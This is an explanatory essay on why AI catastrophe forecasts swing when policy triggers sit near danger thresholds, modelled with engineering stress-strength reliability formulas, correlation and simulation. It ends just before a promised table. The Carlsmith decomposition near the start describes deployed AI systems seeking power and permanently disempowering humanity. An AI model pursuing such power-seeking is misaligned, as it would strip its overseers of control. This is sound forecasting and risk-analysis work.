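# Why AI catastrophe estimates swing when policy triggers sit close to danger thresholds

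## The two levels that decide the estimate

A forecast of AI catastrophe gives the probability of an outcome such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The *headline estimate*, often called "p(doom)", is the overall probability a forecaster reports. Published estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton also told CNN that anyone offering such numbers is making a wild guess.

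Estimates vary partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization. But two forecasters who agree on the definition, and on nearly everything else, can still end up at 5 percent and 60 percent if one expects society to become cautious just before AI becomes dangerous and the other expects it to happen just after.

### Society's response as one factor among several

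Many forecasters break the question into steps. They estimate how likely the first step is, then how likely each later step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. Every estimate after the first is a conditional probability. For example, if rain has a 50 percent chance, and a flood has a 20 percent chance given rain, then rain followed by a flood has a 10 percent chance. The multiplication works even if the steps influence one another, provided each estimate takes the earlier steps as given.

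Working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps, with 2070 as the horizon:

| Step, given the ones before it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and act becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
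| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. It was about 1 percent with all inputs low and about 40 percent with all inputs high. Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10 percent in 2022.

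The fourth and fifth rows both depend partly on whether society corrects course in time, which has no row of its own. Carlsmith expects people to see smaller failures in weaker systems first, so a trillion-dollar failure, the fourth row, means that they did not react well enough to those. The fifth row allows for a recovery even at that late stage. Setting both rows to 20 percent lowers the product to 0.8 percent, while setting both to 90 percent raises it to 16 percent. Those rows cover more than society's response, so this range overstates its share, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on a judgment that the forecaster never wrote down separately.

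*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), treats the policy response as a separate factor. It describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific obstacles prevent powerful AI, humanity bans the dangerous research, powerful AI has no goal that requires destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 percent. At 90 percent each it is 0.01 percent, and at 10 percent each it is about 66 percent. If only the chance of a ban changes and the other three stay at 50 percent, a 90 percent chance of a ban gives a 1.25 percent chance of destruction, and a 10 percent chance of a ban gives 11.25 percent.

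The number for the ban is usually a single figure based on judgment. But a ban helps only if it comes in time, which depends on which of two events happens first, and each event has its own evidence. Placing both events on one scale makes the comparison explicit.

### The scale, the trigger and the danger

A *capability level* is a point on a single scale of how able AI systems are. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. No single benchmark can measure capability over several years, because the best models soon score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to combine the scores. When the same models have taken two tests, comparing their scores shows which test is harder,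 and enough of these overlaps make it possible to place all the tests and models on one scale.

The *danger level* is the capability level at which AI can cause a catastrophe if adequate precautions are not in force. The *trigger level* is the capability level at which a company, a government or several governments start putting binding precautions in place.

A trigger can be an *if-then commitment*, a rule that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged AI companies to make such commitments, and Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained it in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is protection strong enough that ordinary users can't easily get that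 help from the model. If Y is not ready, the developer delays deployment, or development itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such commitments as a key part of leading AI companies' published safety frameworks.

Karnofsky calls X, the ability that makes the harm possible, the "tripwire capability". Despite the name, X marks the danger level, and the trigger can be set lower. Most tests are easier than the real task, and Karnofsky suggests using this difference to leave a buffer, introducing safeguards once the tests show that a model is getting close to X.

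Nobody can measure directly where danger begins, so nobody can be sure that a trigger sits a safe distance below it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) finds estimates of risk still too unreliable to determine decisions by themselves, and advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to check but are only a proxy for risk. Making the threshold more precise doesn't necessarily help. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the risk behind it. Even a precise trigger can therefore fire after the danger threshold has been crossed.

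The definition requires a trigger level to be binding, so a threshold that a company would ignore under pressure doesn't count, even if it is written into the company's policy. Karnofsky warns against expecting voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run.

A trigger can also exist without a document. It may be a *warning shot*, a visible harmful event, short of catastrophe, that could move society to act. Harm alone doesn't determine whether people act. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island injured no one but did lasting damage to nuclear plant construction in the United States, while air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and hasn't led to a systematic ban on the devices that cause it.

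Caution takes effect some time after AI reaches the trigger level, because legislators have to pass laws and engineers have to build safeguards. This lag is the *response delay*. AI keeps improving during the delay, so theамount of capability it gains in that time matters. Suppose danger begins at level 10, the trigger sits at 8, and AI gains two units a year. With a delay of six months, caution takes effect at level 9, one unit short of danger. If AI improved twice as fast, it would reach level 10 by the time caution took effect.

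The *gap*, written *m*, is what remains on average after this subtraction:

$$m = \mathbb{E}[D] - \mathbb{E}[T] - g$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is the expected danger level, $\mathbb{E}[T]$ the expected trigger level, and *g* the capability gained during the response delay. A positive gap means the forecaster expects caution to come first. A *late response* means caution takes effect only after AI has passed the danger level.

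### From 5 percent to 60

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if caution takes effect before the danger level, and 60 percent if it takes effect after. These figures are illustrative, but the first is above 0 because early caution can fail if somebody evades it or the safeguards don't work. The second is below 100 because catastrophe might still be avoided after a late response, for instance if the AI systems turn out to have no goals that bring them into conflict with people.

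This example assumes for now that the response delay is zero and the forecaster knows both levels exactly. If the trigger is half a unit below the danger level, caution begins before the AI reaches that level, and the estimate is 5 percent. Moving the trigger up one unit, to half a unit above the danger level, raises the estimate to 60 percent, even though the AI is no more dangerous and the safeguards are no weaker.

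The whole rise in the estimate happens at one point. Moving the trigger from half a unit below the danger threshold to just below it changes nothing, but moving it slightly further adds 55 percentage points. This is called *knife-edge sensitivity*, a large change in the headline estimate caused by a small change in the gap between trigger and threshold when that gap is near zero. Two forecasters who place the trigger almost identically can publish estimates that differ by a factor of twelve, and a reader who sees only those estimates will think the forecasters disagree deeply about AI.

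The 5 and 60 percent figures are risks over the whole forecast period. Some forecasters calculate such totals from a monthly *hazard*, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard *H*, then converts it to a probability of catastrophe over the period, $1 - e^{-H}$. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than the sum because a catastrophe can happen only once. By this formula, 5 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.05 and 60 percent to about 0.92, so late caution in the example means roughly eighteen times as much cumulative hazard as early caution.

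### Putting uncertainty into numbers

No forecaster knows either level exactly, so an estimate of where danger begins should be a range, with some values more likely than others. Three ideas from statistics are enough to work with such a range.

The standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically lies from its average. A forecaster who puts the danger level at 10 with a standard deviation of 1 would not be surprised by 9 or 11 but would be by 14. The *spread*, written *s*, is the standard deviation of the gap. It combines uncertainty about the trigger level, the danger level and the delay.

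A bell curve, or normal distribution, is a common way to assign probabilities across the range. Values near the average are the most likely, and the probability falls evenly on both sides. About 68 percent of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. The bell curve is a convenient place to start because it needs only an average and a standard deviation, though real beliefs about AI may well be lopsided.

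The cumulative probability at a value is the chance that a quantity turns out at or below that value. On a bell curve, it rises in a smooth S-shape and is about 16 percent at one standard deviation below the average, 50 percent at the average and 84 percent at one standard deviation above. A distance between caution and danger below zero means that caution came too late, so the cumulative probability at zero is the chance of a late response.

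The unit of the capability scale doesn't affect the estimate, because the margin matters only relative to the spread. A margin of half a unit is wide if the spread is a tenth of a unit, but tiny if the spread is three units.

### What a single scale leaves out

Real danger differs by domain. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes separate tripwires for chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and the automation of AI research, and a model could cross one of them long before another. The case for a single scale is that abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same domain and 0.68 between tests in different ones, where 1 would mean that two tests rank models identically. Epoch AI concedes that some of this correlation arises because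 models released years apart differ on almost any task.

The single scale fits less well when it includes people as well as models. Most humans do nearly perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single ranking can fit both patterns, so *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scales. This matters for catastrophe estimates because AI becomes dangerous partly by outdoing the people who would stop it. In practice, the risk is that a trigger responds to coding ability, for example, while the danger comes from biology. A forecaster can run the calculation separately for each domain, or keep the single scale and report a larger spread.

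The danger level also depends on the world around the AI. Karnofsky notes that tight enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make some weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Such controls raise the danger level without any change to the models.

Caution comes in degrees. Carlsmith imagines responses ranging from a laboratory shutting down one misbehaving system to globally coordinated bans. A *response function* is a curve that gives the strength of caution at each capability level. It can be a step, a straight ramp or an S-curve. The 5-and-60 example uses a step, with no caution below the trigger and full caution above it. This is the crudest choice, and it might seem to be the reason the estimate swings.

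The problem may also come from assuming that we know where the step is. The forecaster in the example knew both levels exactly, which no actual forecaster does. How much of the jump from 5 to 60 percent remains once both levels are uncertain?

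## Computing the catastrophe probability from two uncertain levels

The catastrophe estimate still shows most of the jump if the forecaster is only slightly unsure of the gap between the two levels, but little of it if the forecaster is very unsure. A few lines of algebra and a standard spreadsheet function are enough to show this, using the earlier illustrative figures of a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if caution takes effect in time and 60 percent if it doesn't.

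### The chance of a late response

Let *L* be the probability of a late response. Caution then comes in time with probability 1 − *L*, and the headline estimate *P* is the average of the two risks, each weighted by its probability:

$$P = 0.05(1-L) + 0.60L = 0.05 + 0.55L$$

So the estimate is 5 percent plus 55 percentage points times the chance of being late. If that chance is 40 percent, the estimate is 27 percent.

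In this model, every possible future carries a risk of either 5 or 60 percent, and the 27 percent is an average that reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about which kind we live in. Structural engineers average over uncertain assumptions in the same way. *Reliability Analysis Principles*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), has the engineer calculate the chance of failure under each plausible set of assumptions, then weight each result by how probable its assumptions are.

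Finding *L* means asking how much room is left between caution and danger. In any one possible future, that room is

$$M = D - T - g$$

where *D* and *T* are the danger and trigger levels in that future and *g* is the capability gained during the delay. Caution is late when *M* is below zero, and the average of *M* over all possible futures is the gap, *m*.

Suppose *g* is known for now, and the forecaster's beliefs about *D* and *T* follow bell curves. Then *M* follows a bell curve too. (Strictly, *D* and *T* have to be *jointly* normal, which rules out some odd ways of linking them.) Its standard deviation is the spread, *s*, and the square of the spread is

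$$s^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_D^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_D$$

Here $\sigma_T$ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the trigger level and $\sigma_D$ that of the danger level. The correlation, $\rho$ (rho), runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the trigger level tends to be higher when the danger level is higher, and zero if knowing one would not help the forecaster predict the other. When the correlation is zero, only the squared terms remain, so standard deviations of 1 and 1 give a spread of about 1.41. The spread is less than 2 because the two errors sometimes offset each other.

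*M* falls below zero when it lands more than *m*/*s* standard deviations below its average. The probability of that is

$$L = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ (capital phi) is the cumulative probability on a standard bell curve, one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a spreadsheet it is NORM.S.DIST(−m/s, TRUE).

For example, suppose the danger level is 10, give or take 0.4, the trigger level is 9, give or take 0.3, and the two errors are uncorrelated. AI gains 0.5 during the delay. The gap is 10 − 9 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its spread is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The gap equals one spread, so the chance of a late response is about 16 percent, and the catastrophe estimate is about 14 percent.

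Uncertainty about the delay *g* adds another term to the variance, equal to $\sigma_g^2$ if the delay is independent of the two levels. If the forecaster in the example has a standard deviation of 1.2 units for *g*, the overall spread rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and the estimate rises from 14 to 24 percent. The delay then contributes far more to the spread than either level does, so further work on the levels would barely narrow it.

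### An old formula from structural engineering

Engineers have used this calculation for decades under the name *stress–strength reliability*. A beam's strength is the load it can bear, and the stress is the heaviest load it will ever meet. Nobody knows either exactly, and the beam fails if the stress exceeds the strength. In the AI version, the strength is the danger level and the stress is the level at which caution takes effect. The textbook *The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations* suggests that Birnbaum was perhaps one of the first to treat the problem this way, in 1956. The ratio *m*/*s* is called the *reliability index*, which Haukaas (2024), in *The Basic Reliability Problem*, credits to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell.

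The method replaced a practice much like forecasters' current one. Engineers used to express safety as a single factor, the ratio of a structure's strength to its load. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) argued that the probability of failure should replace this factor, because a single value means nothing by itself and only marks the centre of a distribution of possible values. The forecast "Caution will come half a unit before danger" has the same defect, since the probability of catastrophe could be very low or close to 50%, depending on the spread.

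Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) relates the reliability index to the chance of failure. An index of 1.28 means a 10 percent chance, 2.33 means 1 percent and 3.09 means 0.1 percent. If a forecaster estimates a gap of half a unit with a spread of two units, the index is 0.25. A beam with that index would have a 40 percent chance of failing.

Haukaas also warns against mistaking the area where the two bell curves overlap, when drawn on the same axis, for the probability of failure. For example, the curves for two independent levels, each with a standard deviation of 1 and centred half a unit apart, overlap by 80 percent, while the chance of a late response is 36 percent.

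Engineers can estimate failure frequencies by breaking a thousand beams, whereas AI will reach the danger level only once, but this difference is smaller than it seems. *Aspects of Structural Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), notes that most structures are one of a kind, so engineers combine observed frequencies for materials and components with subjective estimates. AI forecasters have much less frequency data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and Raman, 2026) describes a field that still lacks rigorous quantitative methods, and it reviews five research traditions for ideas, including engineering's probabilistic risk assessment. The formula is sound in both fields, but AI forecasters have to rely on judgment for its inputs.

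### How uncertainty shrinks the swing

The table gives the estimate for two forecasters, one who expects caution half a unit before danger and one who expects it half a unit after.

| Spread *s* | Chance of a late response, gap +0.5 | Estimate | Chance of a late response, gap −0.5 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 14% | 84% | 51% |
| 1 | 31% | 22% | 69% | 43% |
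| 2 | 40% | 27% | 60% | 38% |
| 5 | 46% | 30% | 54% | 35% |

The two estimates are still more than 37 points apart at a spread of half a unit, so a modest error bar doesn't solve the problem. At a spread of two units the gap falls to 11 points, and two people who seemed to hold opposite views of AI turn out to disagree only a little.

The slope of the curve shows how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in the gap. $\Phi$ rises at a rate equal to the height of the bell curve, written $\varphi$ (small phi), and a small change in *m* changes *m*/*s* by that amount divided by *s*. So the estimate changes at the rate

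$$\frac{dP}{dm} = -\frac{0.55}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

The slope is negative because a wider gap means less risk. The bell curve peaks at its centre, where $\varphi(0)$ is about 0.399, so at zero gap the slope is 0.22/*s* in size. With a spread of 0.5, the slope is 44 percentage points per unit, so a shift of a tenth of a unit in either level moves the estimate by more than 4 points. With a spread of 2, the slope is 11 points per unit, and the same shift moves the estimate by about 1 point. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the slope at zero gap grows without limit, so even a tiny shift in either level can change the estimate sharply.

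Those figures hold only when the expected gap is near zero. If a forecaster expects a gap of half a unit with a spread of a tenth of a unit, the gap is five times the spread, and small changes in either level barely change the estimate. A narrow spread is dangerous when the expected gap is within a couple of spreads of zero, but harmless when the gap is large, provided the forecaster's confidence is justified.

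The swing from 5 to 60 percent comes from using point estimates, or ranges nearly as narrow, for the gap. Realistic uncertainty about the gap removes the swing by pulling every estimate towards the midpoint between the two risks, (5 + 60)/2 = 32.5 percent. A forecaster who expects a gap of zero gets 32.5 percent whatever the spread.

In this calculation, more uncertainty about the two levels raises a reassuring estimate and lowers an alarming one. Someone who says "5 percent, because the trigger is safely below the danger level" has to raise that estimate after admitting that either level might be elsewhere, while someone who says "60 percent, because society will react too late" has to lower theirs. Whether uncertainty is a reason for more worry or less, and people often assume it is one or the other, therefore depends entirely on the forecaster's starting estimate.

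Uncertainty affects other models differently. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates replaced point estimates with distributions in a model that multiplies a chain of probabilities, and got a best estimate of about 1.6 percent. The essay argued that averages mislead in such a chain, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. One very small factor makes the whole product small, so wide uncertainty about the factors creates many possible worlds with hardly any risk. The two-level model has no such factor. The risk is 5 percent in its low-risk worlds and 60 percent in its high-risk worlds, and uncertainty about the gap changes only the share of each.

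When the spread is wide, the estimate sits near the midpoint of the two risks, 5 and 60 percent, so it depends more on those risks than on the levels. With a gap of 0.5, raising the risk after a late response from 60 to 80 percent adds 3 percentage points to the estimate when the spread is 0.5 and 8 points when the spread is 2. A forecaster who is very uncertain about the levels therefore still needs a good reason for both risk figures.

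The choice of spread, *s*, also needs a justification. A forecaster who dislikes an estimate of 51 percent can lower it to 38 percent by claiming more uncertainty, without learning anything new about AI or governments. Greater uncertainty moves the estimate toward 32.5 percent, which is a strange result because it depends on treating the two orders, caution first and danger first, as about equally likely. A very wide bell curve centred near zero does this automatically. A forecaster with reason to think that societies usually respond late has information about the gap, and should include it in *m* instead of hiding it in a large *s*.

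### When the two levels move together

To keep small changes in either level from sharply changing the catastrophe probability, the forecaster has to be unsure about the distance between the two levels. Being very unsure about each level is not enough, because the levels are correlated and the distance between them can still be fairly certain.

Suppose a forecaster is unsure of each level by one unit, expects a gap of half a unit, and is certain about the delay. With zero correlation, the spread is 1.41, the chance of a late response is 36 percent, and the catastrophe estimate is 25 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, the forecaster is just as unsure of each level, but the spread drops to 0.63, the chance of a late response to 21 percent, and the estimate to 17 percent.

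We can treat each level as the sum of a part that both share and a part of its own. A correlation of 0.8 fits a case where the shared part accounts for 80 percent of each level's variance. Subtracting one level from the other cancels the shared part and leaves only the separate parts. If each level has a variance of 1, the variance of the difference is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.63.

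For the forecaster with a gap of −0.5, the same correlation raises the estimate from 40 to 48 percent. If the correlation reached 1 with equal standard deviations, the spread of the gap would be zero and the estimate would again jump the full distance from 5 to 60 percent, even though nobody could place either level to within a unit.

What would make the levels move together? The capability scale is one candidate. Suppose benchmark scores flatter AI systems, so that a model with a given score can do less in the real world than the forecaster thinks. Danger then begins at a higher score than expected. If society reacts to what AI actually does, the reaction also begins at a higher score, and the gap hardly changes. (A trigger that a legislator has written down as a fixed score would stay where it is.)

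A warning shot can also link the two levels. If AI becomes seriously harmful early, the first visible accidents will probably come early too, and so will the public reaction.

People who write triggers also try to create the link. Karnofsky's if-then commitments start from the dangerous ability itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition from Anthropic's policy with the same aim, in which a capability threshold is a level that indicates a meaningful increase in risk under existing safeguards once a model reaches it. If the company later learns that the risk begins at a higher or lower level than it thought, this definition gives it a reason to raise or lower the threshold to match.

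*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes further and describes a trigger based on a risk model. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI help improves an attacker's chances at each stage of a biological attack, and a computer would draw many combinations from those ranges. Each combination gives an overall chance of success relative to an attack without AI. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of these results exceeded a preset limit, and the paper suggests a doubling as one possible limit. If AI help turned out to be less useful to attackers than people had feared, both the danger and the trigger would come later. The trigger would fire earlier if the experts were less sure, because wider ranges raise the 90th percentile. But the estimates for the individual stages don't exist yet, and the paper concludes that nobody can use such a trigger for now.

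Other facts weaken the link between triggers and danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that no reliable way exists to confirm whether a model has crossed one. It adds that disagreement on either point can block coordinated action. If two companies facing the same danger set different thresholds, something other than the danger must explain at least part of the difference. A trigger also can't track the danger unless the people in charge of it can detect that danger.

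The two levels could also move in opposite directions. If AI proves very profitable at a modest level of ability, companies will put it into more sensitive places, which lowers the level at which it becomes dangerous, and governments will be more reluctant to restrict it, which raises the level at which they act. In the example, though, a correlation of −0.5 raises the estimate only from 25 to 26 percent, while a positive correlation can change it much more.

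An uncertain trigger can be safer than a perfectly predictable one with the same average, as long as it follows the danger threshold closely enough. A trigger fixed at a known score has $\sigma_T = 0$, so the correlation term vanishes and the spread is just $\sigma_D$. With the numbers above, this gives a catastrophe probability of 22 percent, compared with 17 percent for the uncertain trigger with a correlation of 0.8. When the two standard deviations are equal, the uncertain trigger is safer only if the correlation is above 0.5.

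### When a bell curve doesn't fit

A forecaster might think that danger can't begin below level 9, will most likely begin soon after it, and has a small chance of beginning much later. Suppose the average is still 10, the standard deviation is still 1, and caution will certainly take effect at 9.5. The gap is then 0.5 and the spread is 1, so the bell curve gives 22 percent. If the chance tails off exponentially above level 9, the right answer is 27 percent. If the curve is flipped, so that danger begins at level 11 at the latest and has a long tail of earlier possibilities, the answer is 17 percent, even though *m* and *s* are the same in all three cases.

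When the two levels are independent, integration works for any pair of distributions. For each level at which caution might take effect, the forecaster finds the chance that danger has already begun, then averages these chances, weighting each by the probability that caution takes effect at that level. Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength* sets up the equivalent engineering problem for a part whose strength averages 100 megapascals with a standard deviation of 10, under a stress that follows an exponential distribution with an average of 50. The chance of failure is 13.8 percent. The bell-curve formula with the same averages and standard deviations would give 16.3 percent.

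Simulation is usually easier, and it copes with correlation and an uncertain delay. This recipe adapts the one in the NTNU text:

1. Choose a distribution for the trigger level, the danger level and the capability gained during the delay, and choose a correlation $\rho$ for the two levels.
2. Draw two independent numbers, *X* and *Y*, from a standard bell curve. Compute $X' = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Y$, which gives a pair, *X* and *X′*, with the chosen correlation.
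3. Turn each number of the pair into a cumulative probability with $\Phi$. If *X* becomes 0.7, take the trigger level that has 70 percent of the trigger distribution below it. Do the same with *X′* and the danger distribution.
4. Draw a value for the capability gained during the delay, and compute *M* = *D* − *T* − *g*.
5. Repeat 10,000 times or more. The share of runs in which *M* is below zero is *L*, and the estimate is 5 percent plus 55 points times *L*.

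Engineers need many simulation runs because they study rare failures. The NTNU text recommends 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million chance. A late response is much more likely, so 10,000 runs are enough to estimate its probability to within about a quarter of a percentage point, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

The estimate should exclude any run that contradicts what has already happened. If AI has passed a certain level and nobody has started to impose binding caution, the trigger can't be below that level. Excluding runs with lower triggers raises the average trigger level and usually the chance that caution comes too late.

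The recipe has two weak points. The first is that a single correlation doesn't fully describe how two quantities move together, since they may be linked mostly at the extremes or mostly in the middle. *On the distribution of the sum* (2021) adds two standard bell-curve quantities with a correlation of 0.9, linked in five different ways. Across the five, the level that the sum exceeds 5 percent of the time ranges only from 3.00 to 3.21, but the level it exceeds 1 percent of the time ranges from 4.00 to 4.60. A forecaster who claims a 1 percent chance of a late response therefore has to account for the type of link, while one whose gap is near zero can mostly ignore it. The second weak point is the choice of distribution. JCSS warns that results can be very sensitive to the tail, and where several distributions fit the data equally well, it recommends the one that makes the structure look less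 reliable.

The choice of capability scale can also distort the estimate. Changing the units has no effect, but stretching one end of the scale does. Haukaas works an example with a strength of 30 and a load of 20, measuring the margin first as a difference and then as the logarithm of a ratio. Both measures describe the same failure. But when only averages and standard deviations are used, the first gives a reliability index of 1.15 and the second 0.92, which correspond to failure chances of about 12 and 18 percent. Similarly, a belief that is a bell curve on a capability index won't be one on the logarithm of that index. The forecaster should draw both levels on one scale and convert the individual draws if another scale is needed.

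Even an exact value of *L* doesn't show how late a late response is. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, criticize the reliability index for the same omission, since it contains the same information as the failure probability and doesn't distinguish a structure that barely fails from one that fails badly. Their formula for the average depth of a failure applies directly here. With a gap of 0.5, a late response is late by about a quarter of a unit on average if the spread is 0.5, and by 1.4 units if the spread is 2. The step from 5 to 60 percent assigns the same risk to both delays.

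## Testing whether the shape of the response matters

In the 5-and-60 example, caution jumps from nothing to full strength at a single capability level. Governments rarely act like that. They might make companies report test results first, license large training runs a year later, and ban some research only after something has gone badly wrong. Replacing the step with a more realistic ramp or S-curve usually changes the headline estimate by about 3 percentage points or less, while widening the gap from zero to one spread changes it by 19 points.

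A gradual response gives exactly the same estimate as a sudden one with an uncertain trigger level, under conditions that are easy to state. A forecaster who treats the trigger level as uncertain has therefore, in effect, already included a gradual response.

### Why a gradual response equals an uncertain trigger

Let *c*(*x*) be the response function, the strength of caution in force when AI is at capability level *x*. It runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and it already takes the response delay into account. Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls in proportion to the strength of caution at the moment AI reaches the danger level *D*:

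$$\text{risk} = 0.60 - 0.55\,c(D)$$

No caution leaves a 60 percent risk, full caution 5 percent, and half-strength caution 32.5 percent. If the forecaster is unsure of *D* and gives level *x* the probability density *f*(*x*), the headline estimate is the average over all possible danger levels:

$$P = 0.60 - 0.55\int c(x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

Now take a second forecaster, who expects caution to arrive all at once but doesn't know when. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that it has taken effect by level *x*. If danger begins at *x*, caution is in time with probability *F*(*x*), provided that the trigger and danger levels are independent. Averaging over danger levels gives the overall chance that caution is in time, and the estimate is

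$$P = 0.60 - 0.55\int F(x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

The two formulas are identical when *F* and *c* are the same curve, and any response function that rises from 0 to 1 without falling can serve as the cumulative distribution of an uncertain trigger level.

Suppose danger begins at exactly level 11. If caution rises in a straight line from zero at level 8 to full strength at level 12, it is at 75 percent when danger begins, and the risk is 60 − 0.75 × 55 = 18.75 percent. If caution instead jumps from zero to full strength at a level equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12, there is a 75 percent chance that it does so before 11. The risk is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 60, which is also 18.75 percent.

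The integral is the engineers' stress–strength formula again, which *Shiha Distribution* (2026) writes in the same form.

Optimal stopping theory, which studies when a decision maker should halt a random process, has a related result. Solan, Tsirelson and Vieille (2012), in *Random Stopping Times in Stopping Problems and Stopping Games*, proved that several ways of randomizing the moment of stopping are equivalent. Two of these are drawing a number at the outset that settles when to stop and facing a fresh chance of stopping at each stage. If the ramp from 8 to 12 is cut into four stages of one unit, the first method gives each stage a 25 percent chance. The second stops with probability 1/4 in the first stage, then 1/3, then 1/2, then 1, provided the process hasn't already stopped. *Equivalence between Random Stopping Times in Continuous Time* (2014) extends the result to processes without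 separate stages. The equivalence is useful for questioning experts, who may find "if there's no binding law by level 10, how likely is one by level 11?" easier to answer than a question about the whole distribution. But these theorems cover the chance of stopping, not half-strength caution, for which the proof above needs the assumption that risk falls in proportion to the level of caution.

Toxicologists have long interpreted dose-response curves in a similar way. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, explain that the share of people harmed at each dose can be treated as a distribution of individual thresholds. Each person switches abruptly from unaffected to affected, but the population's response is smooth because the thresholds differ. Caution about AI could also rise smoothly if many companies each adopted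 safeguards overnight at different capability levels.

The ramp and the sudden response can produce the same estimate but describe different situations. With the ramp and danger at level 11, everybody faces an 18.75 percent risk. With the sudden response, the risk will turn out to be either 5 or 60 percent, and a forecaster could find out which by learning more about the politics. The two cases therefore call for different research.

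The proof also requires a response that never weakens as capability grows. Regulators can build that in. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for estimating and regulating AI risk continuously, arranges interventions in tiers and proves that a higher risk rating can't select a weaker tier, as long as the thresholds are in order. That guarantee doesn't cover a machine-learned policy trained without this constraint, or a parliament that repealed its AI laws during a recession. If the response curve dips, the first integral still gives an estimate, but no uncertain trigger matches the curve.

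A correlation between the trigger level and the danger level also changes the estimate, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the trigger level alone stay the same. A curve drawn against capability alone can't capture this, so the modeller would need a separate curve for each possible danger level.

### Giving the curves the same midpoint and spread

Since a response function doubles as a cumulative distribution, it has an average and a standard deviation, and a fair comparison holds both fixed. For a symmetrical curve the average is simply the midpoint, the level at which caution reaches half strength. The standard deviation depends on the type of curve:

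- A straight ramp's standard deviation is its width divided by √12, so a ramp with a standard deviation of 1 is about 3.46 units wide.
- A logistic curve, the usual S-curve, is $1/(1+e^{-(x-\mu)/b})$, where $\mu$ is the midpoint and *b* sets the steepness. Its standard deviation is $\pi b/\sqrt{3}$. Cook, in *Logistic / Normal approximation*, turns this around to get *b* = 0.5513 for a standard deviation of 1.
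- A step at a known level has a standard deviation of zero. To compare it with the others, the modeller has to make its trigger level uncertain, for instance with a bell curve of the same standard deviation.

Many apparent effects of shape come from comparing responses with different spreads. Suppose danger begins half a unit above the midpoint. A step at a known level gives a catastrophe estimate of 5 percent, and a ramp with a standard deviation of 1 gives 24.6 percent. A step whose trigger is uncertain by one unit gives 22 percent, so most of the difference of almost 20 points comes from increasing the spread from 0 to 1.

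Another easy mistake is to set the logistic's steepness parameter, *b*, to 1 as if it were a standard deviation. With danger one unit above the midpoint, the logistic then gives 19.8 percent, against 13.7 percent for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the modeller would wrongly conclude that the logistic shape raises the risk. When the two curves have equal spread, the logistic gives 12.7 percent, slightly less than the bell curve. A third mistake is to start a ramp at the level where the step used to be, which moves the midpoint up by half the ramp's width and delays caution on average.

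The table gives the estimates at equal spread for a forecaster who knows the danger level exactly.

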